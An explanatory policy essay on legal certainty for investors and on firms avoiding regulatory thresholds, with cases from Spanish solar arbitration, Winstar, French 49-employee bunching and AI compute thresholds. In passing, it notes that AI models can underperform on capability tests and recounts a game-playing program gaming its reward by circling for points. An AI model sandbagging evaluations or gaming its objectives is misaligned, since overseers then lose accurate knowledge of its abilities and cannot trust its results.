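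Between 2010 and 2014 Spain cut its payments to existing plants. It limited the hours of production that earned the full rate, imposed new levies and finally withdrew the fixed rates. Each plant would instead receive a "reasonable return" over its whole life, initially about 7.4 percent before tax. Past profits counted towards that total, so an investor who had earned a lot in the early years could expect less later. Chambers' *Investor–State Arbitration 2025* (2025) summarizes Spain's defence that the changes were necessary and proportionate, and protected the stability of the electricity market.

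Developers built very little solar power in Spain for several years afterwards. Broken trust is only one possible reason, since Spain had also stopped subsidizing new plants in 2012 and was in a deep recession. Developers returned in large numbers towards the end of the decade, when panels had become cheap enough to need little or no subsidy. They may have returned because they trusted the government again or because they no longer depended on its promises.

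### Winning the case without getting the money

Owners who sued in Spanish courts lost almost every case, according to Chambers. Foreign investors could also take Spain to international arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, and they brought more than 50 claims worth over €10 billion in total. Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review* (2026) reports that Spain had lost 27 of 52 claims. Clyde & Co's *Spotlight on Investment Arbitration in Spain* (2025) counts at least 28 awards to investors, most of them for breach of the treaty's duty to treat them fairly and equitably.

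The American company NextEra, for instance, invested in two solar thermal plants of 49.9 megawatts each. It began its claim in 2014 and won more than €290 million because Spain had disappointed its legitimate expectations, according to PV Tech's *Spain ordered to pay €290m-plus over subsidy u-turn*. In October 2026, twelve years after the claim began, a court in Singapore rejected an appeal by Spain against enforcement.

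Spain had paid only one award by the end of September 2026, about €32 million to the Japanese company JGC (Europa Press' *La Justicia de EE.UU. condena a España al pago de 110 millones* (2026)). El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026) reports 27 unpaid awards worth €1.75 billion. Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) puts the debt at more than €2.3 billion with interest and legal costs, and reports that creditors are trying to seize the fees airlines pay to cross Spanish airspace.

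European Union law is one obstacle to payment. In *Commission Decision 2025/1235* (2025), the European Commission treated a €101 million award to Antin, an investor based in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, as a state subsidy that needs its approval, and ordered Spain not to pay. Courts outside the Union have mostly sided with the investors. The US Supreme Court refused to hear Spain's appeal in June 2026, and by October American courts had issued thirteen judgments against Spain worth about €935 million (Economía Digital, *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU por el conflicto*, 2026). But later in October a Belgian court ruled for Spain, which recovered €75.7 million, according to Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026). Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases* reports that Spain intends to keep fighting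 in the United States as well.

The treaty thus gave foreign investors a right that Spanish owners of identical plants lacked, but it is worth much less to a bank deciding on a loan because it takes more than a decade to enforce. The treaty may still have influenced other governments, which could see that a retroactive cut would bring legal fees and damage their reputations.

### The savings banks that sued

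The American government made a more specific promise during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Its deposit insurer could not afford to close every failing savings bank, so regulators persuaded healthier institutions to take some over. In return, they let the buyer record the amount by which the failed bank's debts exceeded the value of its assets as "supervisory goodwill", a paper asset that counted toward the capital requirement.

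If a bank with $1,000 million of assets and $60 million of capital took over one with assets worth $950 million and debts of $1,000 million, its real capital would fall to $10 million. By recording $50 million of goodwill, it could still report $60 million of capital on $2,000 million of assets, or 3 percent. Without the goodwill, the ratio would be 0.5 percent.

In 1989 Congress decided that such accounting was dangerous and barred savings banks from counting the goodwill. Three institutions that had relied on it sued. Regulators had closed two of them for having too little capital, and the third had survived by raising money from private investors, according to the summary in the official report of *United States v. Winstar* (518 U.S. 839). In July 1996 seven of the nine Supreme Court justices held the government liable for breach of contract, though they did not all agree on the reasons.

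The government had argued that a promise to restrict its own power to make law is binding only if the contract states it unmistakably. Four of the seven justices answered that the contracts did not restrict Congress at all. Congress could still change the capital rules, and regulators could apply the new rules to these banks, but the government had agreed to bear the cost of such a change. The ruling shows how a government can make a credible promise to investors and still respond to a danger, by keeping the power to change the rule and compensating those who were promised otherwise.

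The protection was narrow, however. It came seven years after the law changed, too late to save the two closed banks, and covered only firms that had negotiated with regulators. Even those firms could not count on getting all their money back. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Castle v. United States* describes a later case in which a trial court awarded investors their entire stake in a savings bank, but an appeals court reversed the decision and held that most of them could not sue on the contract.

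### Why a statute is a weaker promise

A firm that builds a data centre because a statute sets a threshold of 10^26 operations has no contract guaranteeing that threshold. Under a long-standing principle of British and American law, a legislature cannot take away its successors' power to repeal its laws. If California amended SB 53 to promise that the threshold would stay until 2035, a later legislature could repeal both the promise and the threshold in the same vote. Kydland and Prescott's problem of time inconsistency therefore remains, however precisely legislators write the trigger.

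Constitutions give investors some protection. German law recognizes legitimate expectations, and the 2012 committee listed better protection for them among its changes. The American constitution limits the states' power to break contracts, including their own. But a state may not be able to promise away its power to protect the public. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court let Mississippi ban a lottery even though the state had sold a company a 25-year charter to run it. An AI developer with a similar charter might lose for the same reason if its models turned out to be dangerous.

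Grandfathering, which exempts existing investments from a new rule, is the simplest protection because the legislature can write it into the statute. It is also the easiest to remove, because a later statute can repeal it. Owners of solar plants in Germany kept their subsidy rates while owners in Spain lost theirs, although both had relied on national legislation. The outcomes differed partly because of courts and politics, and partly because Spain had to pay for its subsidies during a debt crisis.

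A stabilisation clause, common in agreements for mines and oil fields, puts the promise into a contract between the state and the investor. Some clauses exempt the project from later laws, while others let the new laws apply but require the state to compensate the investor for any loss. The second form is safer for the public and close to what the justices found in *Winstar*. A treaty lets investors bring claims outside the country's own courts, but it normally protects only foreign investors, so a domestic AI start-up could not use it.

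### What protection costs the public

Old solar panels rarely become more dangerous, so Germany could exempt existing plants from new rates at a cost that was large but easy to calculate. A 20-year exemption from safety rules would be reckless for an AI model, which can become more dangerous without changing, because people find new ways to misuse it or connect it to more powerful tools.

German solar plants turned out to have a safety problem. Many would have switched off at the same moment if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz, and losing so much power at once could have caused a blackout. The government made the owners accept a refit, but the 2012 bill charged the cost to electricity consumers instead of the owners, half through the renewable energy surcharge and half through grid fees.

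A government could treat AI investors in the same way, and it could stop them from waiting without replacing all their lost profits. In the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to spend 100 on a model, waiting for parliament's decision was worth 22.7 and investing at once only 10. Replacing all the profit lost under the strict duties would take 80. But a promise to pay 30 if the state imposed those duties would raise the firm's worst return from 70 to 100, enough to recover its spending. Investing at once would then be worth 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 100 − 100 = 25, more than waiting.

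A finance ministry that must compensate every laboratory before the law can tighten may prefer to believe that the models are safe, and legislators will probably have to correct AI thresholds more often than solar rates. A laboratory that knows it will get its money back also has less reason to avoid building something harmful. The state could reduce that problem by paying only when it changes the trigger, and not when a firm's model meets the existing one. The public would then bear the risk that legislators chose the wrong threshold, leaving the firm with the risk that its technology proves dangerous.

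The promise could also be much shorter than Germany's. Solar panels need about 20 years to repay their cost, but AI chips lose most of their value within a few years, so a guarantee of perhaps five years would cover most of what a developer spends on them. The buildings and power lines last longer, but their owners could more easily use them for something else if the rules for frontier models change.

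## How firms avoid thresholds, and how rules can be drafted against it

A guarantee protects investors if the state moves a threshold after they have built, but firms can also create a problem for the public by avoiding a threshold that hasn't moved. A firm can stop growing just below the threshold, as many American banks did at $10 billion in assets. It can also change the figure it reports without changing its business. If the trigger depends on a test, the firm can influence the test. It can also lobby legislators to move the threshold.

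Legislators need to know whether firms are staying below a threshold or misreporting their numbers, because the remedies differ. If the duty is light just above the threshold, firms have less reason to stay below it, but false reports will still go undetected. Better measurement can expose those reports, though it doesn't reduce an honest firm's incentive to stay small.

### Forty-nine employees

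Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. These firms must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with their staff and follow costlier procedures for collective dismissals. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more manufacturers with 49 employees than with 50. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4 percent of those with 47 and 2 percent of those with 52.

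The study also estimated what the duties cost. In most countries the number of firms falls with size along a regular curve called a power law. French manufacturers follow this curve up to the mid-forties. There is then a spike at 49 workers and a shortage of firms from 50 to about 59, after which the numbers follow a lower curve. Garicano and colleagues inferred the cost per worker mainly from how far the curve had dropped, and the fixed cost from the spike and the shortage. In their main estimate, the duties are equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on wages, but a negative fixed cost offsets much of this for firms just above the threshold. When a firm hires its fiftieth worker, the duties therefore add about a fifth of one worker's pay, or roughly €6,700, to its yearly costs.

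Garicano and colleagues estimate a loss to the whole economy of 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. The difference comes mainly from unemployment. With flexible wages, lost output is only 0.02 percent of GDP, and nearly all the rest of the loss is what firms spend on complying, which they treat as waste. This overstates the loss if employees value works councils, though the researchers doubt that they do, because wages don't drop above the threshold. In an earlier version, they estimated a loss below 1 percent with flexible wages and above 5 percent with rigid ones, so the total depends heavily on how freely wages can adjust.

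### A spike in the paperwork

Some firms that declared 49 employees may have had more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's headcount from individual workers' payroll records, using the same definition as the tax return, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, firms with 51 tended to leave out two, and so on.

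Employers risked little by under-reporting their headcount. The headcount on the tax return doesn't affect the tax bill, so inspectors pay it little attention, but it is often the only figure that unions and employees can look up. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when the actual headcount did. Firms that under-reported grew about as fast as the others, so the threshold did little to limit their growth, but their employees lost protections they were legally entitled to.

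Garicano and colleagues thought misreporting could not be a major factor, since employers risked heavy fines and the state had 2,190 inspectors in 2009. They also got similar cost estimates from payroll data, because those estimates rest mostly on the lower curve above the threshold and only partly on the spike. They cite the rise in investment per worker just below 50 as further evidence of a real effect. But a firm that employs 51 people and declares 49 will appear to invest 4 percent more per worker without having changed anything. The payroll records are harder to manipulate, so Askenazy and colleagues have the better explanation of the spike itself. Their finding leaves the overall cost of the duties much less certain than the precise figure of 2.3 percent suggests.

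Firms are clearly responding to the law, whether they adjust their real size or only the size they report. Until 1990, France required profit-sharing only in firms with more than 100 employees, and firms bunched at that threshold. The bunching at 100 disappeared after the government lowered the threshold to 50, according to *The Effects of Mandatory Profit Sharing on Workers and Firms*.

### Why a sudden step makes firms stop

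A simple example shows how much avoidance a threshold can cause. Suppose that duties begin at 10^26 operations, or one unit of compute. Each model has an ideal size, and a developer that stops short of it loses $40 million times the square of the shortfall in units. A shortfall of 0.1 units costs only $400,000, because a little less compute hardly matters near the ideal size. A shortfall of 0.5 units costs $10 million.

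If crossing the threshold costs a fixed $10 million, the developer stops at the threshold whenever 40 × s² is less than 10, where s is the shortfall from the model's ideal size. This is true for every s below 0.5, so developers train all models with an ideal size between 1 and 1.5 units at 1 unit, and train none at sizes in between.

Now suppose the duties instead cost $10 million for each unit above the threshold. If a model is already s units below its ideal size, cutting a little more compute loses the developer 80 × s million dollars per unit and saves it $10 million per unit. The developer therefore keeps cutting until s reaches 10/80, or 0.125, unless the model reaches the threshold first. Only models with an ideal size up to 0.125 units above the threshold stop at the threshold, and every larger model ends up 0.125 units below its ideal size.

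| Ideal size above the threshold | Fixed cost: size chosen above the threshold | Fixed cost: total loss | Gradual cost: size chosen above the threshold | Gradual cost: total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 0 | $0.4 million | 0 | $0.4 million |
| 0.3 units | 0 | $3.6 million | 0.175 | $2.4 million |
| 0.6 units | 0.6 | $10 million | 0.475 | $5.4 million |
| 1.5 units | 1.5 | $10 million | 1.375 | $14.4 million |

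The gradual duty is easier on models just above the threshold and harder on those far above it, which suits a law concerned with the most powerful models. But it works only if the charge applies just to the part of the training run above the threshold. Once a French firm reaches 50 workers, the duties cost it money for every worker, including the first 49. If the $10 million per unit similarly applied to the whole training run once it crossed the threshold, developers who would otherwise exceed the threshold by up to 0.625 units would stop at it instead, a wider range than under the fixed cost.

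Cutting the cost of a duty reduces avoidance less than proportionally. If crossing the threshold cost $100,000 instead of $10 million, a hundredth as much, the range of models that developers hold at the threshold would shrink only to a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.05 units. The American state laws could therefore cause some bunching at 10^26 operations even though their duties cost little.

Gradual duties are less predictable in one respect, because measurement errors affect every developer rather than only those near a single threshold. For a run of 3 units, an error of 30 percent is 0.9 units, which changes the cost of the duties by $9 million. Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, also can't be made gradual, although a legislature could scale the number of required tests or the frequency of audits.

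### Has any AI developer done this?

No published evidence shows that a developer has limited a model's training to stay below a compute threshold. Many have crossed one, but others may have stopped short. Bunching just below a threshold would be almost impossible to detect, because only a few dozen AI models are near the thresholds and many developers don't disclose their compute. The French study, by comparison, had data on about 200,000 manufacturers.

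The nearest documented case began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there as the A800 and H800. A year later the Commerce Department banned those too, in a rule that took effect less than a week after its announcement. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's warning to companies that redesigned a chip around a threshold: "I'm going to control it the very next day".

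AI developers can also build a capable model below a training threshold, whether or not they mean to avoid the law. One way is distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Neither the European nor the American rules count the larger model's training toward the smaller model's total. If one company trains both, the American laws still cover that company because of the larger model, so the gap matters most when a different company trains the smaller one.

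Another way to stay under a training-compute threshold is to let a model reason for longer when it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini. It matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1's release, although it probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The European and former US federal thresholds do not count compute spent on answers, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*. He suggests, as an illustration, that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in one design might require only 10^24 in another that uses more compute when answering. The developer pays for that extra compute with every answer, so the method is most attractive where a few good answers are worth a lot, as in a laboratory's own research.

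Developers also report their own compute. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the European Union nor the United States had set up an independent technical means of checking the figures. The European guidelines accept a 30 percent margin of error, so a developer that used 1.25 × 10^25 operations could choose favourable assumptions and report slightly less than the 10^25 threshold.

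Firms can avoid capability triggers in a different way. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous capability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for it. Not looking would be especially harmful now, because the public gets most of its knowledge of these dangers from developers. Models can also underperform on tests, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks the capability.

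### When the measure stops working

A threshold can fail without anyone trying to evade it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses "governance misspecification" to mean that a legal rule relies on a proxy that doesn't serve the rule's purpose. The idea comes from AI safety research. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to win races. The program scored higher by driving in circles to collect bonuses and never finished the course.

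The article's examples include the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which became obsolete in less than six years. The Act made manufacturers of digital recorders pay royalties on equipment used to copy music. Congress expected digital tape to become the usual format and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. An appeals court held that the Act didn't cover the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied its music from a computer, though the court admitted that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

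A party can deliberately avoid a rule while complying with its wording. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, which the treaty's wording allowed. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a ban covering such missiles until 1979.

A proxy can also cover too much. Nevada's first driverless car law, passed in 2011, defined such cars so broadly that it included many ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. A training-compute threshold is likely to cover some models it shouldn't and miss some it should. A European Commission spokesman told Out-Law, a legal news service, that both were already happening, since large numbers of models had probably passed 10^25 operations, while the Chinese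 company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

This makes lobbying over a threshold hard to judge, because a firm that wants it raised for selfish reasons can usually give a good public reason too. American export controls on supercomputers show how often a government may have to change a threshold. In 1991 the controls applied to machines above 195 million theoretical operations per second. The restrictions hurt American manufacturers while foreign computers kept improving, and the Clinton administration raised the threshold six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85 billion. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold of this kind could work. The government still used the measure until 2006.

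Manufacturers had good reasons to want those increases, but each one preserved a failing measure when it would have been more useful to ask whether to replace it. The article recommends regular reviews of whether a rule still achieves its purpose, though it concedes that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. A review with a published timetable reduces certainty for investors slightly if it can only recommend changes, and more if it can make them.

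### Triggers attached to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI instead of individual models. In their sample text, duties apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This spending test would only decide whether the law applies. The duties could cover matters that have little to do with any one model, such as protecting algorithmic secrets or vetting staff.

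If the threshold applied to companies rather than models, officials wouldn't have to decide whether failed training runs count towards a model's compute, or when an updated model becomes a new one. Distilling a model or letting it reason for longer wouldn't take a large company outside the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the threshold to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

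A company could try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Banking, labour and bankruptcy law can already treat connected companies as one, and the American state laws add up the revenue of companies under common control. The United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so it would be hard for one of them to hide a sudden split.

For investors, a spending trigger is about as predictable as a compute trigger, since a firm sets its own budget. The uncertainty lies in which spending counts. The sample text covers research meant to produce models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company could argue for years about which engineers' salaries that includes. The phrase "plans to spend" also makes a firm's duties depend on its intentions, which may change.

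The more serious weakness is that the trigger can miss firms that carry out very large training runs. At the price per operation that Erben and colleagues estimated, a firm that spent money on nothing else could pay for fourteen training runs of 10^26 operations in a year and stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to smaller developers, and admit that they have no very good answer for regulating those developers.

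Combining several measures can close part of this gap, but this depends on whether the law joins them with "and" or "or". California's heavier duties apply only to firms with both a large model and high revenue, so a firm can avoid them by staying below either threshold. If crossing either threshold triggered the duties, a firm would have to stay below both. It would also have to forecast both measures, which is manageable for compute and spending but much harder for a benchmark score. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also favours compute as a first filter. A firm would then know in advance that it must submit to an evaluation, but not what duties would follow.

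### Clauses against avoidance

Tax laws often let officials disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. An AI law could likewise treat a model as above the threshold if its developer kept it below mainly to avoid the duties. That motive would be hard to prove, because smaller models are cheaper to run and answer faster, so a developer nearly always has a commercial reason for choosing one. Honest developers would also lose some certainty, because a model at 95 percent of the threshold might look suspicious whatever the reason for its size. And the rule would not cover models like o3-mini, whose developer may never have thought about the threshold.

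A clause that ignores motive makes planning easier for firms. Under New York's original provision on distilled models, for example, a firm could check whether it had trained its model to imitate a frontier one. But such a clause may cover many small, harmless models, and a firm needs to know how much compute went into the larger model, a figure that model's owner may keep secret. A legislature could spare the harmless models by limiting the clause to distilled models that come close to the larger one's abilities, but firms would then face the uncertainty of testing again.

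*The Governance Misspecification Problem* also recommends stating a law's purpose in its text and telling courts to interpret every provision in light of it. With such an instruction, the judges in the Rio case might have read the Act more broadly. The article finds little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work, though courts have relied on them in several important cases. These clauses disadvantage anyone who relied on the literal wording, as the Rio's manufacturer did when it built a product that the exclusion for hard drives permitted.

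### Independent measurement and the power to designate

The French case suggests a remedy that would barely reduce predictability for investors. Askenazy and colleagues propose that the government enforce the labour laws with payroll records, which employers already file and can't easily falsify. The threshold would stay at 50 employees, and a firm that counted honestly would see no change in its duties.

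Cloud companies hold similar records for AI, since they already log which chips a customer used and for how long in order to bill them. Ansari's hardware study rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use. Such monitoring doesn't cover developers with their own data centres, or add up computing that a customer has spread across several suppliers. Chips that securely count their own operations could help with both, but one estimate he cites is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. Until then, auditors could compare a developer's own estimate of its computing with its chip and electricity records.

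Independent testing of capabilities limits the developer's influence over the result, but a firm can't calculate the result beforehand, and two competent testers may disagree about what a model can do. The law could reduce this uncertainty by specifying the test procedure, though developers could then prepare for exactly that procedure.

The most direct way to deal with avoidance is the power to designate a model below the threshold, which the European Commission has. In the earlier example, a developer that stops at the threshold saves $10 million. If it expects a 75 percent chance that officials will designate the model anyway, it expects to save only $2.5 million, and the range of models that developers hold at the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25 units. But if officials can't tell avoidance from an ordinary small model, a developer that never wanted to cross the threshold faces the same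 75 percent chance of designation, at an expected cost of $7.5 million. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the Commission has broad discretion when it considers a developer's objections.

Raimondo went further still by promising to control redesigned chips "the very next day." She was warning companies against designing chips to stay under the threshold, but her promise also meant that Nvidia could not rely on a rule it had followed exactly. Any firm that had planned to sell the permitted chips for several years had only about one year to do so.

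A legislature could still deter some avoidance, while limiting uncertainty, by allowing designation only for models that used at least half the threshold's compute. Developers far below the threshold would then be as safe from designation as under a fixed number, and the uncertainty would fall mainly on those with something to gain by stopping just short of it. A small distilled model with dangerous abilities would still escape designation unless the legislature wrote a separate rule for such models.
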